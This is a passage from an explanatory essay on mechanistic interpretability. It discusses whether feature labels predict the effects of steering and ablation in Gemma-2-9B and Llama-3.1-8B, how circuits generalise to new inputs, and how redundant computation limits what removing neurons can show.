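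Steering a model (changing its behaviour by changing its activations) requires a label that correctly predicts the effects of those changes. Liu and Deng tested this by switching off 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the passage that activated it most. They measured how much the score of the feature's main token changed, then compared this with the effect of switching off a non-semantic feature of matching strength at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. A researcher who wants the model to say "frozen" less often can therefore make some progress using a label, at least on passages where the feature is strongly active.

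A content description can also be enough to predict behaviour in familiar cases. Feucht and colleagues moved a state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. By treating the state as standing for the total, they could predict most of the results without knowing which neurons had computed that total.

New inputs are harder, as Sutter and colleagues found when they tested a map on unfamiliar names. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that steering has a related problem, since a feature that researchers found where gender and profession go together may work differently where they don't. A researcher who knows which operations lead from input to output can ask whether they will still work on the new inputs. But she can be wrong about a mechanism too. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that researchers identified on one set of prompts but that proved brittle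 on others.

Someone who looks only at what a model represents can also misjudge the effect of further training. In the 2026 study based on Kripke's challenge, they would have seen the model's representation of remainders improve, but the model still failed on longer numbers. To predict that failure, they would have needed to know whether the model had a step it could repeat for each additional digit.

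Researchers have to know which parts of a model do the computation to predict the effects of damage. The label "sum" applies to a layer's whole activation, so they can't use it to identify the 28 neurons on which most of Llama-3.1-8B's addition depends.

Without those neurons, the model still got about a quarter of its sums right. So removing a feature may not prevent an output, because the model may have another way to produce it, as Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network did. Disrupting the circle of months might not stop Llama-3.1-8B from adding six months to August, because it does that sum with ordinary numbers.
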